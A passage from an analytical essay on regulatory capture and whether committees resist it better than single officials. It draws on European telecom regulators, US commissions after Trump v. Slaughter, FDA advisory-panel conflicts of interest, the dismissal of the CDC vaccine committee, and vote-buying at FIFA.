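Penetration is a particularly ambiguous sign of capture because a captured regulator could either lower or raise it. Such a regulator might let operators charge high prices, which would keep some households from subscribing. But it might also give operators cheap radio frequencies and light obligations, which could help them expand faster. Evidence on prices, profits or decisions that went against the operators would be more informative.

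The contrast between the two markets could also have other explanations. A single director may decide faster, and speed could matter more for mobile networks if they need new licences and frequencies more often. Households in countries with poor fixed networks may rely on mobile connections instead. Countries also choose how to organise their regulators, so those that trust one official with so much power may differ from the others in ways the controls don't capture. Studying regulators before and after they switched between a board and a single director would address some of these problems.

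The missing effect in fixed broadband is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample of 33 countries could easily fail to detect a moderate effect. In a sample that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Finding a significant result in only one market also doesn't prove that the markets differ. In an invented example, if having a single director went with 6 points more mobile penetration and 3 points more fixed penetration, each with a standard error of 2.5, only the mobile estimate would be significant. But the difference between the two estimates would be 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 if the errors were independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

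The study raises a useful question for any oversight body, whether the parties it supervises will contradict one another. AI companies might on some issues but not others. A company that gives away its models and one that sells access to them could want opposite rules on publishing models, and each would have reason to challenge the other's evidence. But both might want an oversight board to have little power to stop a release. The board would then hear the same argument from every company and would need its own investigators, whatever its size.

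The finding also doesn't cover capture by governments. A director general who resists mobile operators may still depend on the appointing minister. This is one reason American lawyers argue about whether a single person should run an agency.

Comparing the prices or profits that American utility commissions of different sizes allow could test more directly whether additional members help. Primeaux and Mann, in *A Seemingly Unrelated Regression Analysis of Regulator Selection and Electricity Prices*, compared elected and appointed regulators instead. Appointed regulators seemed to hold electricity rates down more in data from 1967, but elected regulators seemed to hold some rates down more in data from 1973 and 1979. Even a consistent difference would have been hard to interpret, because an elected regulator might keep prices low to please voters when the company needs money for repairs. The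 reversal within six years suggests that the broadband result could also depend on when Bergman and Fredén measured it.

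## American regulatory commissions, their chairs and the president

When Congress sets up a regulator, it chooses between a single director and a commission, often of five members. Critics of commissions want a single director to be the default. They argue that a director gets more of the agency's legal tasks done, and that the public knows whom to blame when the agency fails. Commissions began as court-like bodies that decided individual cases, and the critics see less reason for them now that regulators mostly write general rules. They also suggest that industries may capture commissions more severely than they capture single directors.

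That last claim fits the earlier findings that a committee can be easy to stall and that its members may feel less responsible, though it sounds odd. The press probably also pays less attention to the choice of a fifth commissioner than to that of a director. The claim is hard to test, like the theory about European broadband regulators.

Most American legal scholars think commissions are harder to capture than individual decision makers, according to Phillips's *Commission Chairs*. They argue that a captor has to win over a majority, that members watch one another, and that those who lose a vote can publish a dissent that alerts Congress. In 2018 Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, called the multimember structure "a critical substitute check" on agency heads whom the president doesn't control. Staggered terms help too, because a captor who influences one round of appointments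 gets only part of the commission.

The evidence that commissioners deliberate is weaker. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, whom Phillips cites, concluded that limits on how many members may come from one party bring in people with different views, but they could not tell how much those people deliberate. Phillips observes that even critics of commissions assume the members have roughly equal power.

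### Commissions with a dominant chair

In December 2021 three Democrats on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, tried to publish a request for information about bank mergers. The chair, Republican Jelena McWilliams, was the only other member and opposed it. She decided what the board voted on and the agency's staff reported to her, and the general counsel refused to have the request published. The majority could vote down anything McWilliams proposed but couldn't publish its own request. McWilliams announced her resignation at the end of the month, and Phillips thinks that pressure from Congress and the prospect of a lawsuit contributed. A determined majority may therefore win eventually, but only after a public fight.

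Phillips examined the laws that govern 82 federal commissions. Most of the commissions have a strong chair, who directs the staff and controls the agenda. The other members, called associate commissioners, have any legal power to restrict what the chair does in fewer than one in five. Phillips also cites a count from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), where chairs withheld their full support from only 119 of 9,279 orders, or 1.28%. That figure is weaker evidence of the chair's power than the laws are. The rate could be low because chairs refuse to schedule votes they would lose, or because their party holds the majority.

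*The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions* (Phillips, 2024) explains that Congress never planned to give chairs so much power. The members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887, chose their own chair, whose only extra power was to reimburse expenses. Commissioners hired their own staff, and later each supervised one or more of the agency's bureaus. In 1949 a commission led by former president Herbert Hoover found that regulatory commissions often did administrative work badly, and President Truman then transferred much of that work to the chairs. Congress still expected a majority of commissioners to set policy. But during the 1960s many commissions turned from deciding cases to writing rules, and a chair who directs the people drafting a rule has a lot of influence over its content.

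The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 was meant to open up government, but it made this worse. Feinstein and Zaring (2024), in *Disappearing Commissioners*, point out that the act requires commissioners to hold certain meetings in public but doesn't cover a single commissioner talking to staff. Chairs therefore have a reason to work out policy with their staff instead of with the colleagues most likely to object. One FCC chair also barred career staff from communicating with other commissioners without the chair's approval.

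The chair of the imaginary AI committee steered it by controlling the agenda, and a chair can also do this when the options lie on a single scale. Suppose rules can range in strictness from 0 to 10, the existing rule is at 2, and the middle commissioner wants 5. That commissioner prefers anything between 2 and 8 to the existing rule, so a chair who wants 9 can propose 7.9 and win. A chair who wants 1 can't get a majority for it, but can keep the rule at 2 by proposing nothing.

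The effect on capture depends on what the captor wants. The table assumes that each person has an independent 20% risk of capture, that anyone not captured opposes the captor, and that nothing reaches a vote without the chair's consent.

| Who decides | Captor can block a new rule | Captor can force one through |
|---|---|---|
| Single director | 20% | 20% |
| Five equal commissioners | 5.8% | 5.8% |
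| Five commissioners with a strong chair | 22.2% | 3.6% |

A commission with a strong chair is the hardest of the three to push into action, but it is slightly easier to block than a single director because a captor can succeed through either the chair or a majority of the commission. The four extra commissioners therefore add no protection against an industry that mainly wants to be left alone. They may add none in enforcement either, since Feinstein and Zaring note that the enforcement directors at several commissions report only to the chair.

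Associate commissioners have also been leaving sooner. Feinstein and Zaring collected data on 684 current and former members of eleven commissions. Associates stayed an average of 6.0 years in the 1980s and 3.9 in the 2010s, while chairs showed no similar decline. They suspect that associates leave because the job has lost much of its influence. The timing is consistent with this, but partisan conflict or better-paid work elsewhere could also explain the shorter stays.

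Early departures weaken the protection that staggered terms offer. If a commission has four associate commissioners who each stay six years, a president fills about 2.7 seats in a four-year term. If they stay 3.9 years, the president fills about 4.1, or about one appointment for every seat. Feinstein and Zaring also expect shorter stays to lead more former commissioners to become lobbyists.

Presidents have a quicker route as well, because they choose most of the chairs. By Phillips's count, a president could probably replace 55 of the 82 chairs at will, 31 of them without a further Senate vote. A replaced chair normally remains a commissioner, but the new chair controls the staff and the agenda.

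### Job protection and the single director

Removal protection most clearly separated commissioners from ordinary officials, because it meant the president could dismiss them only for a reason listed in law. The leading case was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), until the Supreme Court overruled it in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy disagreements, but the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature and a court, and that nobody can rely on an official to resist a person who may dismiss them at any time.

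Commissions' independence never depended on removal protection alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in *Slaughter* that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had no such protection in law but were generally independent in practice. Datla and Revesz's *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* surveys features ranging from party balance to control over an agency's own lawsuits and finds no single one that makes an agency independent.

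Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with a single director, who served a five-year term and whom the president could dismiss only for cause. The bureau's money came from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so Congress couldn't punish it through the annual budget. These protections made the bureau hard to influence from outside during a director's term, but a single appointment could change its whole policy.

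In October 2017 the bureau adopted a rule restricting payday loans. Its director left the following month, and by January 2018 the bureau had announced under an acting director, Mick Mulvaney, that it would reconsider the rule. The next reversal, in February 2025, was faster. President Trump dismissed the director, Rohit Chopra, one of the three Democrats in the FDIC dispute, and within ten days another acting director had told staff to stop most of their work.

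By then the director had lost the protection against dismissal. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), a law firm that the bureau was investigating challenged that protection, and the Supreme Court ruled that the president must be able to dismiss a single director at will. Three justices in the majority suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a commission like the FTC. According to Ballotpedia, *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended the ruling to the head of the federal housing finance agency. For six years, American law let Congress protect commission members from dismissal by the president, but not a director who held the same power alone.

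A commission could slow a new president down. In January 2025 Trump named a new FTC chair and the previous one resigned, which left two Republicans and two Democrats. Republicans could set the agenda but couldn't pass anything without a Democratic vote until March, when Trump dismissed both Democrats. Still, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her *Slaughter* dissent that nobody could seriously doubt the FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next. The main difference from the consumer bureau was that the FTC changed more slowly, and a slow commission also takes longer to recover if an industry has captured it.

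### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two dismissed Democrats, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court under some 80 laws.

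Much of the opinion argues against committees. Roberts recalls that most early American states had governors who could act only with a council's consent, and that George Washington blamed the committees of the Continental Congress for delay and "unpunishable Neglect of Duty". The framers therefore chose a single president. Quoting an earlier case, Roberts writes that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". This is close to the critics' argument for single directors, though Roberts applies it to the president, not to the head of each agency.

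The majority also denies that removal protection keeps politics out of an agency. It argues that commissioners who don't depend on the president often depend more on Congress. If so, protection shifts the risk of capture from the president to Congress. But Congress is a very large committee, so it would usually find it harder than a president to give a commissioner instructions.

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution doesn't mention limits on removal and that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years. Her most relevant point for capture is that a commission's safeguards depend on one another. By law, no more than three of the FTC's five members may belong to the same party, and members serve staggered seven-year terms. If the president can dismiss members at will, the party limit no longer guarantees any opposition,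 because the president can remove the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Members can also serve their full terms only if the president allows it. Enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

Sotomayor also points out that presidents already influenced commissions by choosing their chairs and shaping their budgets. Phillips had used the same point to argue that courts should allow removal protection. But if chairs already followed the president, the ruling may change commissions' behavior less than it appears to. Its larger effect may be on the other members, who could previously vote against the chair and publish a dissent without risking their jobs.

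Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the power gained by the president, who now controls how these agencies make rules and judge disputes as well as how they enforce laws. Congress had perhaps given them this combination of powers only because it expected them to be independent.

### The Federal Reserve, and the commissions since

On the same day, the Court protected one committee, the Federal Reserve Board, whose seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing one of them, Lisa Cook, for cause. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the Court ruled five to four that Cook could keep her position because the president hadn't given her enough notice or a chance to respond. Without these requirements, a president could dismiss any governor by announcing an untested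 cause. The majority upheld the governors' protection because of the country's "long tradition of independent central banking", as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

In *Slaughter*, Sotomayor asks why this reasoning should stop at monetary policy. A president could bend other decisions for short-term advantage too, and her list of affected agencies includes the one that regulates nuclear power. The Federal Reserve's exception rests on history, since the early Banks of the United States were also largely free of presidential control. It doesn't show that central banks are easier to capture or that their capture does more harm. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the justices left open how much executive power the Federal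 Reserve may use while its governors are protected.

Elsewhere, commissioners have lost most of their job security. Trump had dismissed dozens of them by the time of the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had also dismissed Democrats from the bodies that handle job discrimination, civil servants' appeals and product safety. A new commission that could make binding rules for AI companies or sue them would almost certainly fall under the same ruling.

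When the Court ruled, the FTC had two members, both Republicans. In November, Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, one of the agency's directors, to join them, according to Appel's *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner* (2026). At the FCC, Anna Gomez is the only remaining Democrat. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) shows that Democratic senators have been asking for nominees from both parties since April 2025. Trump has instead nominated a third Republican and left a Democratic seat open, according to Law360's *Dems Vow More FCC Oversight, Want Their Seats Filled*. Members of the same party can still disagree, but they are less likely to write the dissents that defenders of commissions count on to alert Congress.

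Congress could respond without restoring removal protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to approve a decision. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, a four-vote threshold would force the president's party to win at least one vote from outside the party. The law would have to require four votes however many seats were filled, or the president could get around it by dismissing members. A president who dismissed every member from outside the party couldn't use the commission against anyone, but could still stop it from acting. This is the same trade-off between forcing and blocking decisions, and a commission that can't act would suit an industry that wants no enforcement.

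### Industry capture and presidential control

Whether a president who directs a commission has captured it depends on whether the commission is supposed to be independent of the president. The majority thinks an FTC commissioner who follows the president's policy is doing the job properly, and voters can judge the result. The dissenters think Congress created the commission so that some decisions would not depend on who was in office. Under either view, a president's influence is different from an industry's.

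Presidential control can undo industry capture. A president elected on a promise to deal with an industry can now dismiss commissioners who have grown too close to it, where earlier presidents had to wait for terms to expire. But a company that wins the president's favour no longer has to persuade three commissioners, because the president can replace any who refuse. It may gain influence over several commissions at once, which makes the president a possible source of common-cause capture across much of the government. The president's favour is probably harder to win than a commissioner's, because presidents attract far more attention and have many other supporters to satisfy. For a large company that several agencies regulate, winning it could still be easier than influencing each agency separately.

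Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a change of policy after an election is industry capture only if the industry deliberately helped to cause it. The test has become harder to apply. Under the old law, a president who dismissed a commissioner had to give a reason that a court could examine. In his letter to Slaughter, Trump said only that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and a president dismissing a commissioner as a favour to a company could write the same letter.

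## American medical advisory committees: paid experts and replaced members

American regulators also take advice from committees of outside experts, who keep their regular jobs and may earn money from the companies whose products they judge. These advisers usually have even less job security than the commissioners whom presidents can now dismiss. Most research on how payments relate to members' votes covers the committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. In June 2025, the Health Secretary dismissed all the members of the federal vaccine committee, which made it a test of what one official can do to a whole committee.

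### Drug companies and their advisers

Before the FDA decides on a drug, it may ask one of its advisory committees to examine the evidence in public and vote on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Most members are scientists and doctors. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) reports that committee meetings preceded 21% of the FDA's approvals of new drugs in 2001.

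The FDA often relies on its advisory committees but doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, although ten of the eleven committee members who voted had opposed treating its main trial as primary evidence that it worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. A company that captures a committee must therefore still convince the agency, which can also approve a drug after an unfavorable committee vote.

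A member has a financial conflict of interest if they have a tie, such as a consulting fee, a research contract or shares, to a company that the decision affects. The simplest remedy is recusal, where the member sits out the vote. The FDA has often preferred to grant a waiver. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, the FDA's tests for a waiver in 2006 were whether the interest was too small to affect the member's integrity and whether the agency's need for the member outweighed the conflict.

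Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings held by 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. HealthDay's *FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest Assessed* reports that 73% of these meetings included at least one voter with a declared conflict, but only 1% of committee members recused themselves. About a fifth of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined whether members' financial ties to drug companies were associated with more favorable votes. The data cover 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes on 1,168 questions between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter related each vote to the member's reported financial interests, and distinguished members with ties only to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from those who also had ties to its competitors.

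The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote among members with a given kind of tie to the odds among members with none. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. The last column converts each ratio into a probability, assuming that a member without ties would favour the sponsor half the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable vote |
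|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, only for the sponsor | 4.97 | 83% |

Members with ties to several competing companies voted much like members with none. This suggests that depending on one company influences votes more than taking industry money does. A consultant who loses one of several clients still has income from the others, and a vote that pleases the sponsor may annoy its rivals.

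But the evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than it looks. As in the European broadband study, only one of the two estimates was statistically significant (p = 0.03 for ties only to the sponsor, and 0.48 for ties to competitors as well). These p-values imply that the gap between the estimates is slightly smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The odds also don't show that money changed anyone's vote. Companies probably invite doctors who already think well of their drugs to join their advisory boards, and doctors who dislike a drug may decline, so some of these members might have voted yes anyway. This makes the figure of nearly five for advisory boards especially hard to interpret.

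In later research, the link between conflicts and votes depended on how a conflict was defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found that members with conflicts under the FDA's own narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained votes better than their conflicts did. The broader definition may include more leading specialists, who work with many companies and may be quicker to spot a weak trial. If so, banning everyone with a company tie would remove some of the committee's most critical members.

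Even a strict rule can miss ties that pass through another organisation. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who may be active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. According to Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, the FDA has given less attention to these ties than to those of the committees' scientific members.

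Declarations made before a meeting also can't include money that arrives afterwards. In 2018 the journalist Charles Piller reported in Science on payments to 107 doctors who had voted on FDA committees. Over almost four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in earnings or research support from the makers of drugs their committees had backed, or from competing companies. A captor could reward votes this way without giving members anything to declare beforehand, and it would know whom to reward because FDA votes are public. But companies and the FDA both seek out the best-known doctors in a field, so the payments may not be rewards for votes. Comparing later payments to members who voted for a drug with payments to those who voted against it would help distinguish these explanations.

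### When a biased member changes the decision

A member's bias changes a majority decision only when the other members are almost evenly split. Suppose a committee has 13 members, roughly the average number of votes per question in Pham-Kanter's data. Suppose also that everyone votes independently, and that members without ties have a 50% chance of favouring the drug, while members tied only to the sponsor have a 60% chance.

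| Who decides | Chance of a favourable decision |
|---|---|
| One expert without ties | 50% |
| One expert tied to the sponsor | 60% |
| 13 members, one of them tied | 52% |
| 13 members, four of them tied | 59% |
| 13 members, all of them tied | 77% |

A committee dilutes one member's bias to about a quarter of the effect it would have if that person decided alone. This advantage almost disappears when four members have financial ties, and a committee on which every member has them is much more biased than any one of them would be alone. The calculation also assumes a close question. If the evidence convinces most members either way, a few biased votes will hardly ever matter.

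Lurie and colleagues found that more than a quarter of committee members had financial ties to industry, but that excluding them wouldn't have changed the final result of any meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The FDA's supporters took this as proof that its conflict-of-interest policies were working. A paper that Gaffney (2015) describes in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* also concluded that conflicts had little practical effect on outcomes.

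Lurie and colleagues were less reassured. They calculated a relative risk of 1.1, meaning that a result in the drug's favour was about 10% more likely when there was a conflict of interest. They wrote that "such a level of bias would never be tolerated in a jury" (quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). The comparison is a little unfair, because juries often have to be unanimous, while a committee that decides by majority can outvote a biased member.

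Still, recounting the votes without conflicted members underestimates the influence they can have, because their arguments may have persuaded colleagues with no ties. A wide margin doesn't prove independence either, since a captor in the vote-buying models prefers to win comfortably. The evidence supports only the conclusion that members with declared conflicts seldom decided the outcome by their votes alone.

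### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its recommendations have legal effects that an FDA committee's votes lack. Insurers must pay in full for the vaccines the committee recommends, and a federal programme that serves low-income children buys vaccines from a list the committee draws up. These effects make the committee worth capturing even though it is formally only an adviser.

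On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the committee had long suffered from conflicts of interest and approved vaccines almost automatically. His department said that without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

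These are two different reasons. A conflict of interest affects a particular member on a particular vote, so that member can sit out the vote while everyone else stays. Dismissing the whole committee makes more sense if all the members share the problem, such as how earlier governments chose them. The remark about 2028 concerns control of the committee and would apply equally to members with no financial ties.

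Kennedy named the first replacements two days later. Choosing members had normally taken about two years and included references, disclosure forms and a review by a steering committee, according to federal judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Kennedy had been in office for less than four months, so his search must have been much shorter, leaving less time to check the new members for conflicts of interest.

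The new committee soon changed its advice. In June 2025 it voted for flu vaccines without the preservative thimerosal. In September it stopped recommending routine COVID vaccination and left the choice to patients and their doctors. In December it voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to vaccinate babies against hepatitis B if the mother had tested negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes.

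Truthout's *Judge Blocks CDC Childhood Vaccine Changes Made by RFK Jr Panel Picks* reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, accusing Kennedy of "packing" the committee to get the opinions he wanted. Kennedy and his critics thus accused each other of defending a captured committee, but he blamed the vaccine industry for the capture and they blamed him.

The critics' case is stronger than many allegations of capture, because one official removed the old members, chose the new ones and got several of the changes he favoured within months. Kennedy had already shown what he wanted in May 2025, when he ordered the CDC, without consulting the committee, to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. But the votes alone are not enough to tell whether he influenced the new members after choosing them or chose people who already agreed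 with him. The new members also didn't always vote as a bloc, since three votes were cast against the hepatitis B change.

In the dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, the Supreme Court's majority thought commissioners should follow the president's policy. The law on advisory committees, by contrast, requires a fair balance of viewpoints and protection from "inappropriate influences by both the appointing authority and any special interest", in the words of an earlier appeals court ruling that Murphy quotes. By this standard, a secretary can capture a committee just as a drug company can.

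### The court case

In March 2026 Murphy ruled that the medical groups were likely to win their claim that the new committee was unlawful. Its charter, which Kennedy had signed, requires members to have knowledge of immunisation or expertise in vaccines. Only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included an emergency doctor, a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon, whom Murphy accepted as experts in their own fields. Murphy also criticised the government for rushing the selection without explanation.

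Murphy found the committee unbalanced and didn't go on to decide whether Kennedy had improperly influenced it. Focusing on balance made the case easier to win, since judges can compare a member's career with a written list of qualifications but can rarely prove why someone voted as they did. It also limits what the rule can prevent, because a secretary who found 15 qualified vaccine specialists with the views he wanted would have been much harder to challenge on expertise.

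Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and the committee's three votes. The two newest members, whom Kennedy had appointed after the groups asked for the order, stayed on. By Murphy's count, four of the 13 had relevant experience. Balance is a property of the whole committee, so a court that finds a committee unbalanced can't easily say which members should go.

Government lawyers Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". They appealed only the part of the ruling that suspended the 13 members. Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that at a hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said the order didn't explain why suspending the members was legally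 justified.

By then the committee hadn't met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government argued that the committee no longer had enough members to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines, and that any new appointments would probably need the court's approval. The order prevented changes to vaccine advice by a committee that may have been captured, but it also left the country without a working committee. Anyone who wanted to keep new vaccines off the recommended list would have gained from the delay.

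### Seventeen members and one appointing official

An official who can replace every member at once creates a risk of common-cause capture, even for a committee of 17. Suppose a company has an independent 20% chance of capturing each member, and there is also a 5% chance that the secretary replaces the members to bend the committee's decisions. The company would capture a majority only about 0.3% of the time, so nearly all of the total risk of about 5% comes from the secretary.

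A single adviser facing the same two risks would be captured about 24% of the time. So the committee protects well against companies that have to win over members one by one, but is as exposed to the secretary as a single adviser would be. The members' staggered terms didn't help, because the dismissals cut a wait of about three years to two days.

The secretary could also weaken the committee without changing its members' votes. Medical associations used to take part in its working groups, which study the research and draft the recommendations that members vote on. Kennedy removed some of their representatives, calling the associations special interest groups. This may have removed a source of bias, but it also removed people who might have caught mistakes before a vote.

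In January 2026 the CDC's acting head cut the number of vaccines routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, on the advice of three other health officials and without a recommendation from the committee. Murphy suspended this change too, because Congress had written the committee into several laws on vaccine coverage and the CDC therefore couldn't ignore it. Those laws gave the committee some protection that job security for its members couldn't have, since a secretary who may ignore a committee has no need to capture it.

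Other health committees have been inactive for long periods. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which decides what preventive care patients receive free, normally meets three times a year. When Kennedy named eight new members to the 16-member body in September 2026, it had not met for a year, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026). He had earlier removed its chair and vice chair, and the Supreme Court had confirmed his authority over it in 2025. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee last met in 2024, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). An official who controls a committee's calendar can stop it from giving unwelcome advice without dismissing anyone, although not every missed meeting was an attempt to silence the members, since a government shutdown caused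 one of the task force's cancellations.

After the changes to the official schedule, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine recommendations. Kennedy can't replace the academy's experts, so doctors and parents could compare the two lists and see where the government had departed from the academy's advice. But the academy's list doesn't have the same legal force. On the day it appeared, Kennedy called it "corporate-friendly" and warned that recommendations that differ from the CDC's list don't carry the same protection from lawsuits.

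## Buying votes at FIFA and the UN Security Council

Kennedy could change the vaccine committee's advice because he appointed its members. A country that wants to host the football World Cup, or wants the United Nations to approve a war, can't choose who votes, so it has to persuade or pay the people who do. Investigators have looked for such payments at FIFA, which governs world football, and economists have looked for them at the UN Security Council. The vote-buying models so far had only one buyer, but at both of these bodies rival buyers may want opposite results.

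### FIFA's executive committee

Until 1964 the FIFA congress, in which every national football association has a vote, chose the World Cup hosts. The choice then passed to an executive committee, which had 24 members by 2010. FIFA made the change partly to spare voters from lobbying. According to *Report on the Inquiry into the 2018/2022 FIFA World Cup Bidding Process*, by the ethics investigators Garcia and Borbély, the committee had argued that canvassing cost the associations money and strained friendships, and that many delegates voted without having seen the facilities.

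The new voters had little to fear from the congress. Six continental confederations picked every member except the president, and in more than 50 years the congress had not rejected a nominee or removed a sitting member.

The clearest account of a sale concerns the May 2004 vote on who would host the 2010 tournament. It comes from *United States of America against Charles Blazer*, the US Department of Justice's charges against an American member of the committee, who pleaded guilty in 2013. According to the charges, a representative of Morocco's bid offered one of Blazer's senior colleagues $1 million for a single vote. The colleague later told Blazer that South Africa's government would pay $10 million to a football organisation the colleague controlled. Blazer understood this to be payment for three votes, and the colleague promised him $1 million of it.

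South Africa won by 14 votes to 10. If those three members had voted for Morocco instead, Morocco would have won 13 to 11. According to the charges, South Africa couldn't arrange to pay the $10 million from government funds, so FIFA sent it out of money it would otherwise have given the country for the tournament. South African officials deny that the payment was a bribe.

The committee voted by secret ballot, which should have discouraged buyers because they couldn't check how members had voted. According to the same charges, Morocco's bidders had already taken this risk when they paid Blazer's colleague for a vote on the 1998 tournament, which went to France. They may have kept trying because the sums were small compared with the gain from hosting. Garcia and Borbély write that a host can expect billions of dollars in extra revenue.

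In December 2010, FIFA's executive committee chose two World Cup hosts on the same day, Russia for 2018 and Qatar for 2022. Only 22 members voted, because FIFA had suspended two after an undercover newspaper investigation. A month after the suspensions, FIFA's finance committee approved a $200,000 bonus for every executive committee member, including the two who were suspended.

American prosecutors later alleged that Ricardo Teixeira of Brazil and Nicolás Leoz of Paraguay took bribes to vote for Qatar, and that Jack Warner of Trinidad received $5 million to vote for Russia. The Jakarta Post's *New bribe details on 2018, 2022 World Cup votes as execs charged* (2020) reports that they also alleged an unnamed person promised $1 million to Rafael Salguero of Guatemala. Qatar and Russia deny the allegations, according to the Kyiv Post's *Qatar and Russia deny allegations of bribery surrounding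 World Cup bids*. These were the prosecutors' first direct, formal allegations about the vote, according to RNZ's *New allegations of FIFA corruption* (2020), and they came more than nine years after it. The evidence was slow to emerge even though any of the 22 voters might have talked.

A few votes could have mattered. Qatar beat the United States 14 to 8 in the final round. If three of Qatar's supporters had switched, the vote would have been tied and FIFA's president would have cast the deciding vote. Russia won with 13 of 22 votes, so losing two would have forced another round.

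Garcia and Borbély conducted more than 75 interviews and collected about 200,000 pages of documents. They decided to open ethics cases against nine current or former committee members, for conduct ranging from accepting gifts to obstructing the inquiry. These cases did not prove that anyone had bought either tournament. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the inquiry found "no evidence" that Russia's bid team or Vladimir Putin had unduly influenced voters. But the computers the Russian team had used no longer existed, which weakens that finding.

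The inquiry also heard about members trading votes. Geoff Thompson of England said he had agreed to support South Korea for 2022 in return for Chung Mong-joon's vote for England in 2018. Chung denied it. Garcia and Borbély blamed the decision to award two tournaments at once, which gave members something to trade. Four voters came from countries bidding for 2018 and another four from countries bidding for 2022. A single official choosing both hosts would have had no colleague to trade votes with.

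### A larger electorate

In 2013 FIFA gave the final choice of host back to the congress, which now has 211 members. At $1 million a vote, buying a majority of the 22 voters in 2010 would have cost $12 million, while buying a majority of the congress would cost $106 million and require at least 106 associations to cooperate. Votes from small associations might be cheaper, though, and some hosts spend far more than $106 million on stadiums alone.

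The congress held its first contested vote under the new system in 2018, when it chose the United States, Canada and Mexico over Morocco to host the 2026 World Cup by 134 votes to 65. FIFA published how each association voted. The winners had forecast a profit of about $11 billion for FIFA, more than twice Morocco's figure, and FIFA shares its income with the associations. When so many people vote, a bidder may do better to openly promise all of them a benefit than to secretly pay each one. Such offers are legal and rivals are free to match them, but they favor the most profitable bid, which may not be the best.

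A public threat can also reach a large electorate at once, while a briber would have to approach each voter separately. Before the vote, President Trump publicly asked why the United States should support countries that lobbied against its bid.

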